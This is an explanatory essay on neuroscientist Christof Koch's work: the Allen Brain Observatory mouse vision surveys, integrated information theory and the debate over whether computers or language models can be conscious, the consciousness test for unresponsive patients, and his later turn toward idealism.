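In *Modular Biological Complexity*, Koch (2012) argued that some futurists were ignoring how complicated living systems are. They predicted that computers would be able to simulate a whole human brain within a decade, and that people would then understand it, end all disease and "upload" themselves. Unlike a gas, whose parts are all alike, a brain has huge numbers of different parts, which interact over distances from nanometres to metres and over times from microseconds to years. To understand such a system completely, scientists would have to test a large fraction of these interactions.

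Koch measured the problem with the Bell number, B(n), which is the number of ways to divide n different things into groups. Three parts, A, B and C, can all stay separate, can form one group, or can form a pair (AB, AC or BC) with the third part left over, so B(3) = 5. Larger values follow from the rule

B(n + 1) = C(n,0)·B(0) + C(n,1)·B(1) + … + C(n,n)·B(n)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The reasoning is to add one new part, choose the k old parts that are not in its group, and then group those k parts in every possible way. With B(0) = B(1) = 1 and B(2) = 2, four parts give 1 + 3 + 6 + 5 = 15. Ten parts give 115,975.

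A single synapse has about 1,000 kinds of protein on its sending side alone. In Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar reports Koch's estimate that working through the interactions of the visual cortex's 2 million neurons would take around 10 million years, even allowing for Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power.

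Koch thought that modules might make the problem manageable. Engineers group the components of a circuit into units and then need to consider only how the units interact. Suppose that ten parts form two modules of five. There are 52 ways to group the parts inside each module and 2 ways to group the modules, which makes 106 cases to check instead of 115,975. This reduction depends on the parts of one module not interacting individually with those of the other. Jogalekar points out that nobody knows how to define the brain's modules, and that their membership might change from moment to moment.

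The Bell number is a worst case, because a neuron connects to thousands of others, not millions, and scientists often understand a system without testing every combination of its parts. Koch's argument is a good answer to anyone who promises complete understanding within a decade, but it is much less useful for estimating how long a good theory of the cortex would take.

### Sixty thousand neurons in the mouse

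MindScope's main facility, the Allen Brain Observatory, began by testing the standard model of vision. About 60 years earlier, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had recorded from cats and monkeys and found neurons that respond only to particular features, such as an edge at a certain angle in a certain place. In the standard model, these neurons detect the pieces of a scene, and higher brain areas respond to increasingly specific combinations of them. But Hubel and Wiesel had to search with a single electrode for cells that responded well, which Koch compared to watching a widescreen film through a few pinholes.

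The observatory's mice carried a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters a neuron, as happens when the neuron fires. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up. Staff fixed each mouse's head under a microscope. The mouse was awake and could run on a disc while it faced a screen. It saw striped patterns, small spots, photographs and film clips, including the opening shot of Orson Welles's *Touch of Evil*, which has a lot of movement and no cuts. It saw each of 118 photographs 50 times, for a quarter of a second each time. The repetition mattered because a neuron that fires once during a picture may have done so by chance.

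Saskia de Vries, Jérôme Lecoq and Michael Buice led the analysis, with Koch and Reid as senior authors. It covered nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of 243 mice. According to the Allen Institute's *These visual neurons don’t work the way scientists thought, study finds* (2019), fewer than 10 percent of the neurons fitted the textbook model. About 60 percent responded reliably to something, but in a more specialised way than the model predicts. The remaining 30 percent or so were active but did not respond reliably to anything on the screen. This group was larger in the higher visual areas. Whether the mouse was running explained only a little of the variation.

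The mouse results don't show that Hubel and Wiesel were mistaken about cats and monkeys, whose vision is much sharper at the centre of gaze. The unresponsive neurons may respond to things that the team never showed. The size of the unresponsive group also depends partly on the method. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* compares the microscope data with the institute's electrode recordings, which used the same patterns, photographs and films. A larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings, partly because glowing proteins and electrodes pick up different samples of neurons. The low share of neurons that fit the textbook model is therefore solid evidence against it as a general account of mouse cortex, but better instruments could change the exact percentages.

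### Following the signal with electrodes

Calcium signals are too slow to show which of two neurons fired first. For the second survey, the team inserted up to six Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles covered with recording sites, into each mouse's brain. *Survey of spiking in the mouse visual system reveals functional hierarchy* (Siegle, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports on about 100,000 units, most of them probably single neurons. After strict quality checks, the team analysed 58 of the 87 experiments.

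Siegle and colleagues wanted to know whether visual signals in the mouse pass through a series of areas in order, as they do in monkeys. Anatomists had already ranked the areas by the pattern of their connections, but almost every visual area in the mouse is connected to every other, so signals might not have followed the ranking. The team looked for pairs of neurons in which one tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of the other, and found about 16,000 such pairs among 2.1 million. On average, neurons in V1 fired first, and those in the area at the top of the anatomical ranking fired last. Across all pairs of areas, the order of firing agreed well with the anatomy: the correlation was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The order disappeared when no picture was on the screen.

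Higher areas also responded later to a flash, responded to larger parts of the scene and stayed active for longer. In a separate test, 12 mice learned to lick a spout when a picture changed, and the higher areas signalled the change more strongly. These results support the idea that the areas form a hierarchy with plenty of feedback. Neither survey could show what a mouse consciously sees, so they bear only indirectly on Koch's older question.

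### Who has used the data

The institute published the first microscope recordings in July 2016 and the electrode recordings in October 2019, in both cases before its own scientists had published their analyses. By the end of 2022, de Vries and colleagues counted 104 papers and preprints that reused the recordings, with first authors at 50 institutions.

Some of these papers answered questions that the surveys' designers hadn't asked. One group found that seeing a striped pattern once weakens the cortex's response to the same pattern for up to 22 seconds, even if the mouse sees other patterns in between. At least three other groups studied the hippocampus, which the probes had to cross to reach deeper visual areas. Programmers have used the recordings to test software that identifies neurons. *MouseNet* compares the responses to the 118 photographs with those of an artificial neural network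 built to resemble the mouse's visual cortex.

Scientists were still analyzing the electrode data in 2026. *Relative timing and coupling of neural population bursts in large-scale recordings* examines how bursts of activity in different areas line up in time. *Bracket Coding* proposes that visual activity consists of stretches of stable representation separated by coordinated jumps, and that this pattern grows stronger higher up the hierarchy.

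Outside researchers anywhere can also propose new experiments through OpenScope, and the observatory's staff carry them out. The staff numbered nearly 100 when the program launched (Medical Xpress, 2018).

### The objections to big neuroscience

Many neuroscientists fear that large planned projects will take money from small laboratories, where most new ideas start. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter against the Human Brain Project, a European plan to simulate the brain, complaining that it was too narrow and might draw funds from other research.

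Koch replies that biology needs the mixture of small laboratories, national laboratories and international institutions that physics already has. Other scientists agree that some tasks are too big for one group. Medical Xpress (2015) quotes six of them, including Rafael Yuste of Columbia University and George Church of Harvard, who called for shared centres similar to astronomical observatories. The worry about money is a weak objection to the Allen Institute itself, because its budget came largely from one donor, and $100 million is about 0.3 percent of the $33 billion that Koch says the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends on biology each year. The free data probably help small laboratories, especially those that can analyse recordings but cannot afford to make them. A network of observatories funded by public grants would be harder to defend on these grounds.

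The lack of a theory is a more serious problem. The institute collected its surveys without a specific hypothesis so that people could use them for many purposes. De Vries and colleagues, Koch among them, admit that methods for interpreting such large datasets are lagging, because many of the field's theories date from a time of small recordings. A survey can refute a model, as the microscope data did, or test an existing idea, as Siegle and colleagues did with the anatomical ranking, but it does not supply a new one. In 2020 Koch said that after eight years of building tools, his team was ready to spend five years harvesting insights into how the mouse cortex turns visual information into perception and behaviour. Many specific findings have followed, but there is still no accepted account of how the cortex does this.

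### The end of the presidency

On April 6, 2020, the Allen Institute announced that Koch would hand over leadership of its brain science division to Hongkui Zeng. The ten-year plan was nearly over, and for the next 16 years the division was to work only on cell types and their connections. MindScope became a separate programme with Koch as its chief scientist. ARC-Cogitate's biography says that he stepped down to concentrate on MindScope. He may also have been glad to give up management. Two years earlier, he had told Physics Today that making decisions that directly affect people was "quite trying and often not very enjoyable".

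Koch deserves credit for the observatory in particular. He proposed it to Allen, led the programme that built it and was a senior author of both surveys, although the electrode paper alone has about 90 authors. The gene atlases that made the institute well known were well under way before he arrived. Zeng, who had been there since 2006, led the work on cell types during and after Koch's presidency, and Allan Jones ran the wider Allen Institute as chief executive.

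From 2021 Koch combined his work on MindScope with his post at the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation. He has since given up all executive duties in Seattle. In *The Passions of Christof Koch*, he describes himself as "a regular scientist" at the institute again, with the title of meritorious investigator, and still lists the claustrum among his research interests.

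## Integrated information theory, the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation and the turn to idealism

While at the Allen Institute, Koch became the best-known advocate of integrated information theory (IIT), although he had once ridiculed this kind of theory. At a conference in Tucson in 1994, David Chalmers suggested that explaining consciousness might require ideas from information theory. John Horgan recalls in Scientific American's *Christof Koch on Free Will, the Singularity and the Quest to Crack Consciousness* that Koch confronted Chalmers at a cocktail party and called the idea untestable and therefore useless. Koch told Chalmers he might as well say that the Holy Ghost comes down and makes brains conscious. When Horgan asked him about IIT in 2012, Koch answered that only an information-theoretical account was "rich and powerful enough" to settle which systems are conscious.

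Koch had changed his mind by 2009, when he argued for IIT in *A "Complex" Theory of Consciousness* in Scientific American. One reason was that the search for neural correlates left some questions unanswered. Tononi and Koch (2014) point out in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* that the cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it do not complain of any loss of consciousness. A list of correlates cannot explain why. It is also of little help in judging whether premature babies, octopuses or computers are conscious, because they differ too much from the healthy adults in whom researchers found the correlates.

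### How the theory works

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, explains the idea with a digital camera. Its sensor has a million photodiodes, each of which distinguishes only light from dark. Together they have 2^1,000,000 possible states, enough to give every frame of every film its own state, but nobody thinks the camera sees anything. Tononi attributes this to the photodiodes not affecting one another. In *What Is the Fundamental Nature of Consciousness?* (2012), an excerpt from Tononi's book about a fictional Galileo who investigates the mind, Galileo imagines slicing the sensor in half, and the camera still takes the same pictures. The sensor generates a million bits of information, but none beyond what its separate photodiodes generate, so its integrated information is zero. By contrast, cutting the connections between the two halves of a human brain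 seems to leave two conscious minds where there was one.

The symbol for integrated information is Φ (phi). To calculate it in the 2004 version, Tononi divides a system into two parts, A and B, replaces A's output with random noise, and works out how many bits of the noise make a difference to B. This is the effective information from A to B. Adding the same quantity for the other direction gives the total for that cut:

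EI(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Φ is the total at the system's weakest link, the cut across which the two parts affect each other least, allowing for their size.

If two switches each copy the other's last position, setting the first at random determines the second's next position. That is 1 bit of influence, and the same holds in reverse, so Φ is 2 bits. A second pair could be placed beside the first without connecting them. A cut through either pair would still break 2 bits of influence, but a cut between the pairs would break none, so Φ for all four switches is zero. The theory treats them as two systems of 2 bits each, which Tononi calls complexes, and assigns no experience to the group of four.

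Later versions of IIT start from experience. According to Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, every experience exists for its subject, is specific, forms one whole, has definite limits and has a structure. IIT turns each property into a requirement on physical causes and effects. The requirement of definite limits, called exclusion, means that where possible complexes overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. Without exclusion, a brain would also contain many slightly smaller minds, each lacking a neuron or two.

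The theory explains why the cerebellum seems to contribute little to consciousness: its circuits form many separate modules, like the pairs of switches. It also explains why people can lose consciousness in a seizure, when huge numbers of neurons fire together and the brain has few different states left. More strangely, it predicts that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire, and stop contributing if something disables them. Theories based on neural activity predict no difference between silent neurons and disabled ones.

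Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, because the number of ways to divide a system grows too quickly with its size. Four units can be divided into two groups in 7 ways, and 117 units in about 8 × 10^34 ways. A full analysis must also examine the subsets of those units. Koch's 1994 complaint is therefore still partly justified. IIT gives definite numbers, but only for systems far simpler than any creature known to be conscious.

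### *Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist* (2012)

Koch's first book about the theory, *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*, combines memoir with the argument that consciousness is a basic property of integrated systems. He told Horgan that writing it helped him resolve a conflict between his Catholic upbringing and his scientific view of the world.

The neuroscientist Tristan Bekinschtein, in Times Higher Education (2012), enjoyed the book's bluntness and described its position as a light version of property dualism, the view that mental properties exist in addition to physical ones. He was less happy with the last chapter, in which a god sets off the Big Bang and then never intervenes. This shocked him after Koch's defence of testable hypotheses in the rest of the book.

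John Searle, who had praised *The Quest for Consciousness*, was much harsher about IIT in The New York Review of Books in 2013. He argued that information can't explain consciousness because it exists only relative to a conscious observer. The rings of a tree, for example, are information about its age only to someone who knows how to read them. Koch and Tononi replied that "information" in IIT means the effects that a system has on itself, whether or not anyone is watching. This is a good answer to Searle's objection, since the two switches constrain each other without an observer, but it doesn't explain why such effects should feel like anything.

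### *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019) and conscious computers

According to Bekinschtein, Koch thought in 2012 that people might one day upload conscious experiences to computers. *The Feeling of Life Itself*, subtitled *Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't Be Computed*, argues the opposite.

Koch's position is close to panpsychism, the view that everything has some degree of mind. In Closer To Truth's *Koch Compares Integrated Information Theory with Panpsychism*, he agrees with panpsychists that consciousness is a fundamental property of reality and exists in small amounts in simple systems. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out the third version of IIT, describes a "minimally conscious" photodiode made of a light detector and one memory element that feeds back to it. But under IIT, mere collections, such as a heap of sand or a group of people,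 are not conscious.

According to IIT, experience is a system's causal power over itself. It therefore depends on how the hardware is connected, which changing the program does not alter. Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. In 2014 they expected digital computers to experience "next to nothing", however intelligently they behaved.

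In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Koch and Tononi, designed a basic computer of 117 units to simulate a system of four simple on-off units. The computer stores the four-unit system's rules and needs eight updates to work out each step, but it reproduces the system's sequence of states exactly. The four units form a single complex with a high Φ for their size. The computer as a whole has no Φ and divides into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. When the team had the computer simulate a different system, its own structure hardly changed, even though the two simulated systems differed greatly in structure. They report that grouping the computer's parts into larger units does not change these results.

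The example shows what IIT implies, but it is not independent evidence that computers lack experience, because the calculation assumes IIT. It also applies to one type of design, in which information passes through a few central bottlenecks. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the brain's, or quantum computers could be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) goes further and accepts that a silicon brain with the right causal structure would be as conscious as a person. Koch is less cautious in *The Passions of Christof Koch*, where he writes that digital computers can never be conscious and that it will never feel like anything to be a large language model. His claim is a reasonable reading of IIT for language models on conventional chips, though the published calculation covers 117 units and a modern chip has billions.

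### The functionalist reply

Koch's opponents on this question are functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on what a system does or how it is organised, regardless of what it is made of. Many people in AI expect conscious machines. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent expected it by 2100.

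Kanai and Ma (2026) reply to Findlay and colleagues in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They agree that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, and that copying a brain's behaviour is not enough for consciousness, since a giant table of stored answers could do that. But they argue that if consciousness depends on a brain's internal organisation, a computer with the same organisation is conscious, even if it is called a simulation. Showing that a computer has this organisation would require interfering with its internal states and checking that they respond as the brain's would.

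Kanai and Ma disagree with IIT about two assumptions. The first is the choice of units. They object that treating pieces of hardware as the units is an outside observer's decision, because the system's own natural units might be combinations of many pieces. The calculations with larger units answer this objection in part, but they do not cover every combination. The second assumption is exclusion, which rules out a system being conscious at more than one scale at once. Without it, a simulated brain might have experiences even though the transistors underneath it form a different set of complexes. Kanai and Ma show that Koch's firm "never" depends on a postulate that no experiment has tested, though they do not try to prove that exclusion is false or argue that any existing computer is conscious.

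In 2026 Tononi co-wrote an article in *Nature* with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block. They concluded that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious" and that researchers should assume this by default. Their reasons differ, and Seth's rest largely on the biology of living things, which IIT does not require for consciousness. The conclusion about silicon is therefore broader than IIT alone supports.

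In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) objects to the article's sharp distinction between intelligence and consciousness. Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that anything an AI system could do in a test counts as intelligence and so never as evidence of consciousness. But researchers have learned about consciousness in people by comparing what the brain does with and without it, and have linked it to functions such as monitoring one's own thoughts. The criticism of the definition is fair, though a supporter of IIT could reply that such functions are good evidence in people because people have similar brains, and that computers lack this similarity. Fleming thinks experiments should determine whether these functions need biology.

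### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, a few months after Koch conceded his bet with Chalmers, 124 researchers, including Fleming, signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They were annoyed by news reports that presented IIT as a leading theory tested by the Cogitate experiments. They thought the experiments had tested only some predictions loosely related to the theory, and that its core claims were untestable. They also worried about the consequences of a theory that might attribute consciousness to plants, early fetuses or inactive circuits. Chalmers, who does not endorse IIT, thought the word "pseudoscience" was out of all proportion.

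The two sides set out their positions at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. The critics repeated that the theory's central claims lacked empirical support and explained why they considered it unscientific. Tononi, Koch and colleagues replied that the dispute was between two paradigms, one starting from experience and the other from the brain's functions. In a third article, Alex Gomez-Marin and Seth asked both sides to stop labelling each other.

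Two technical objections are more damaging than the label. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, although it does nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted the calculation and replied that the grid would be conscious. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that for any network with feedback, an engineer can in principle build one without feedback that behaves identically, a mathematical fact that *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* also accepts. According to IIT, the first network is conscious and the second is not. Since the two would give the same answers in every experiment, including the same reports of what they felt, no behavioural test could show that IIT is right about them.

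Erik Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that this kind of problem affects theories based on function as well as those based on causal structure. Hoel helped develop IIT as Tononi's doctoral student, but he writes in *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious* that probably none of the current theories is correct.

Supporters of integrated information theory agreed in advance on what would count against it and then published the failed predictions, so "pseudoscience" is the wrong word for it. But the critics are right about the gap between the theory and the tests. Cogitate could not measure Φ anywhere, although it could check whether the back of the cortex holds the content of an experience.

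### A test for unresponsive patients

The most useful result connected with IIT is a test for consciousness in people who can't speak or move. Some patients who survive a coma open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, and doctors need to know whether they are conscious. Marcello Massimini, Tononi and colleagues developed a method that Koch often calls "zap and zip". A magnetic coil held against the head sends a pulse into the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response. Software turns the recording into a grid of ones and zeros showing where and when the brain responded, then compresses it much like a zip file. In deep sleep the response stays local or is much the same everywhere, so the file shrinks a lot. In a conscious brain different areas respond in different ways, so the file stays large. The test produces a number between 0 and 1, called the perturbational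 complexity index.

In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues calibrated the test on 150 people, both healthy and brain-injured, who could report whether they were conscious, either at the time or after waking. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. The team then tested patients with severe brain injuries. Of 38 who showed small but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the threshold. Of 43 who showed none, 9 also scored above it, which suggests that about a fifth of such patients may be conscious without being able to show it. Nobody can confirm that these nine were conscious, because they couldn't report what they experienced.

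Koch has started a company, Intrinsic Powers, with a group of clinicians to develop a device based on this approach and bring it into hospitals.

Marshall and colleagues count the test as a success for IIT because the theory predicted, before anyone had measured it, that consciousness needs a brain response that is both varied and unified. They acknowledge that many newer theories also claim to explain the result. The prediction deserves some credit, but the index does not measure Φ, and the test would be just as useful if IIT were false. A supporter of the workspace theory would also expect a pulse to spread further and in more complicated ways through a conscious brain.

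### The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation

Koch has been chief scientist of the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation since 2021 and has directed its scientific strategy. Its founder is Elizabeth R. Koch, a daughter of the American industrialist Charles Koch and no relation to Christof Koch. She wants to help people understand and overcome the limits of their own perception, which the foundation calls the "Perception Box". According to the foundation's *Christof Koch, Ph.D*, his task is to find out how the brain determines and restricts what people perceive, and to develop ways to loosen those restrictions.

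The foundation pays for scientific and clinical research on how neurons give rise to consciousness. It lists Tononi as a member of its advisory board, and his laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison received a grant from it for work on the fourth version of IIT. The foundation has therefore supported a theory that its chief scientist and one of its advisers promote. Other scientists can check the mathematics themselves, but the theory would benefit more from experiments by people with no stake in it.

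### *Then I Am Myself the World* (2024) and idealism

Koch's most recent book, *Then I Am Myself the World*, describes what consciousness is according to IIT and how people might expand it. It treats mystical, near-death and psychedelic experiences as subjects for scientific study. According to Nautilus, Koch has considered some very speculative ideas, including a conscious internet and fusing several minds by connecting their brains, but he is deeply sceptical about uploading minds.

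The book draws on two of Koch's own experiences. One, which he describes in the opening chapter as a near-death experience, took away his fear of death in the first days of the Covid pandemic. In the other, he encountered what the writer Aldous Huxley called "Mind-at-Large". Öz (2026) reports what is apparently the same event in *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?* Koch was sitting alone on a beach when the boundary between himself and the world dissolved. He calls it the most meaningful experience of his life and says it "flipped my view of reality".

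Koch used to be a physicalist, believing that everything is ultimately physical, but he now favours idealism, the view that mind is the basic stuff of reality. He presented his case in April 2026 at a symposium of the Bial Foundation in Porto, Portugal, and developed it in an essay, still unpublished in August 2026, that he shared with the news site ScienceAlert. He discusses a version called analytic idealism, which holds that the brain filters or shapes consciousness rather than producing it. Koch accepts that injuries, anaesthetics and electrical stimulation can change or abolish a person's awareness. He argues that neuroscience has not solved the hard problem, and that science may have to revise its basic assumptions, as physics did.

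Koch does not offer his experience on the beach as scientific evidence, and it could hardly serve as such, since a physicalist would also expect an unusual brain state to produce unusual feelings, including a feeling of unity with the world. The filter theory has a similar weakness. If damage to a filter of consciousness has the same effects as damage to a producer of it, studies of brain injuries cannot show which of the two the brain is. Wilkins (2026), in *Wild New Paper Claims Human Brain Doesn't Produce Consciousness*, doubts that the view will be easy to prove and quotes Koch as saying that the most important task is to turn such insights into "empirically testable hypotheses". In 2024, Koch also co-authored a proposal with Hartmut Neven, head of quantum computing at Google, that quantum superposition creates conscious experience, though Koch considers it "unlikely to be true".

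Idealism fits IIT in some ways. Both start from experience as the one certain thing, and IIT defines the physical only as the power to cause and undergo effects, which leaves room for the view that reality is fundamentally mental. But IIT also assumes realism, the existence of a persistent world that researchers can manipulate and observe. Exclusion is a bigger problem. If Mind-at-Large were a single conscious whole that included human brains, exclusion would allow either the whole or the individual people to be conscious, but not both. An idealist could avoid this by saying that Mind-at-Large is not a complex, but then IIT would not apply to it.

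IIT also suggests a simpler explanation of Koch's experience on the beach. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a system can experience "pure presence" while almost inactive. A brain in that state might lose the sense of a boundary between self and world without contacting any larger mind.
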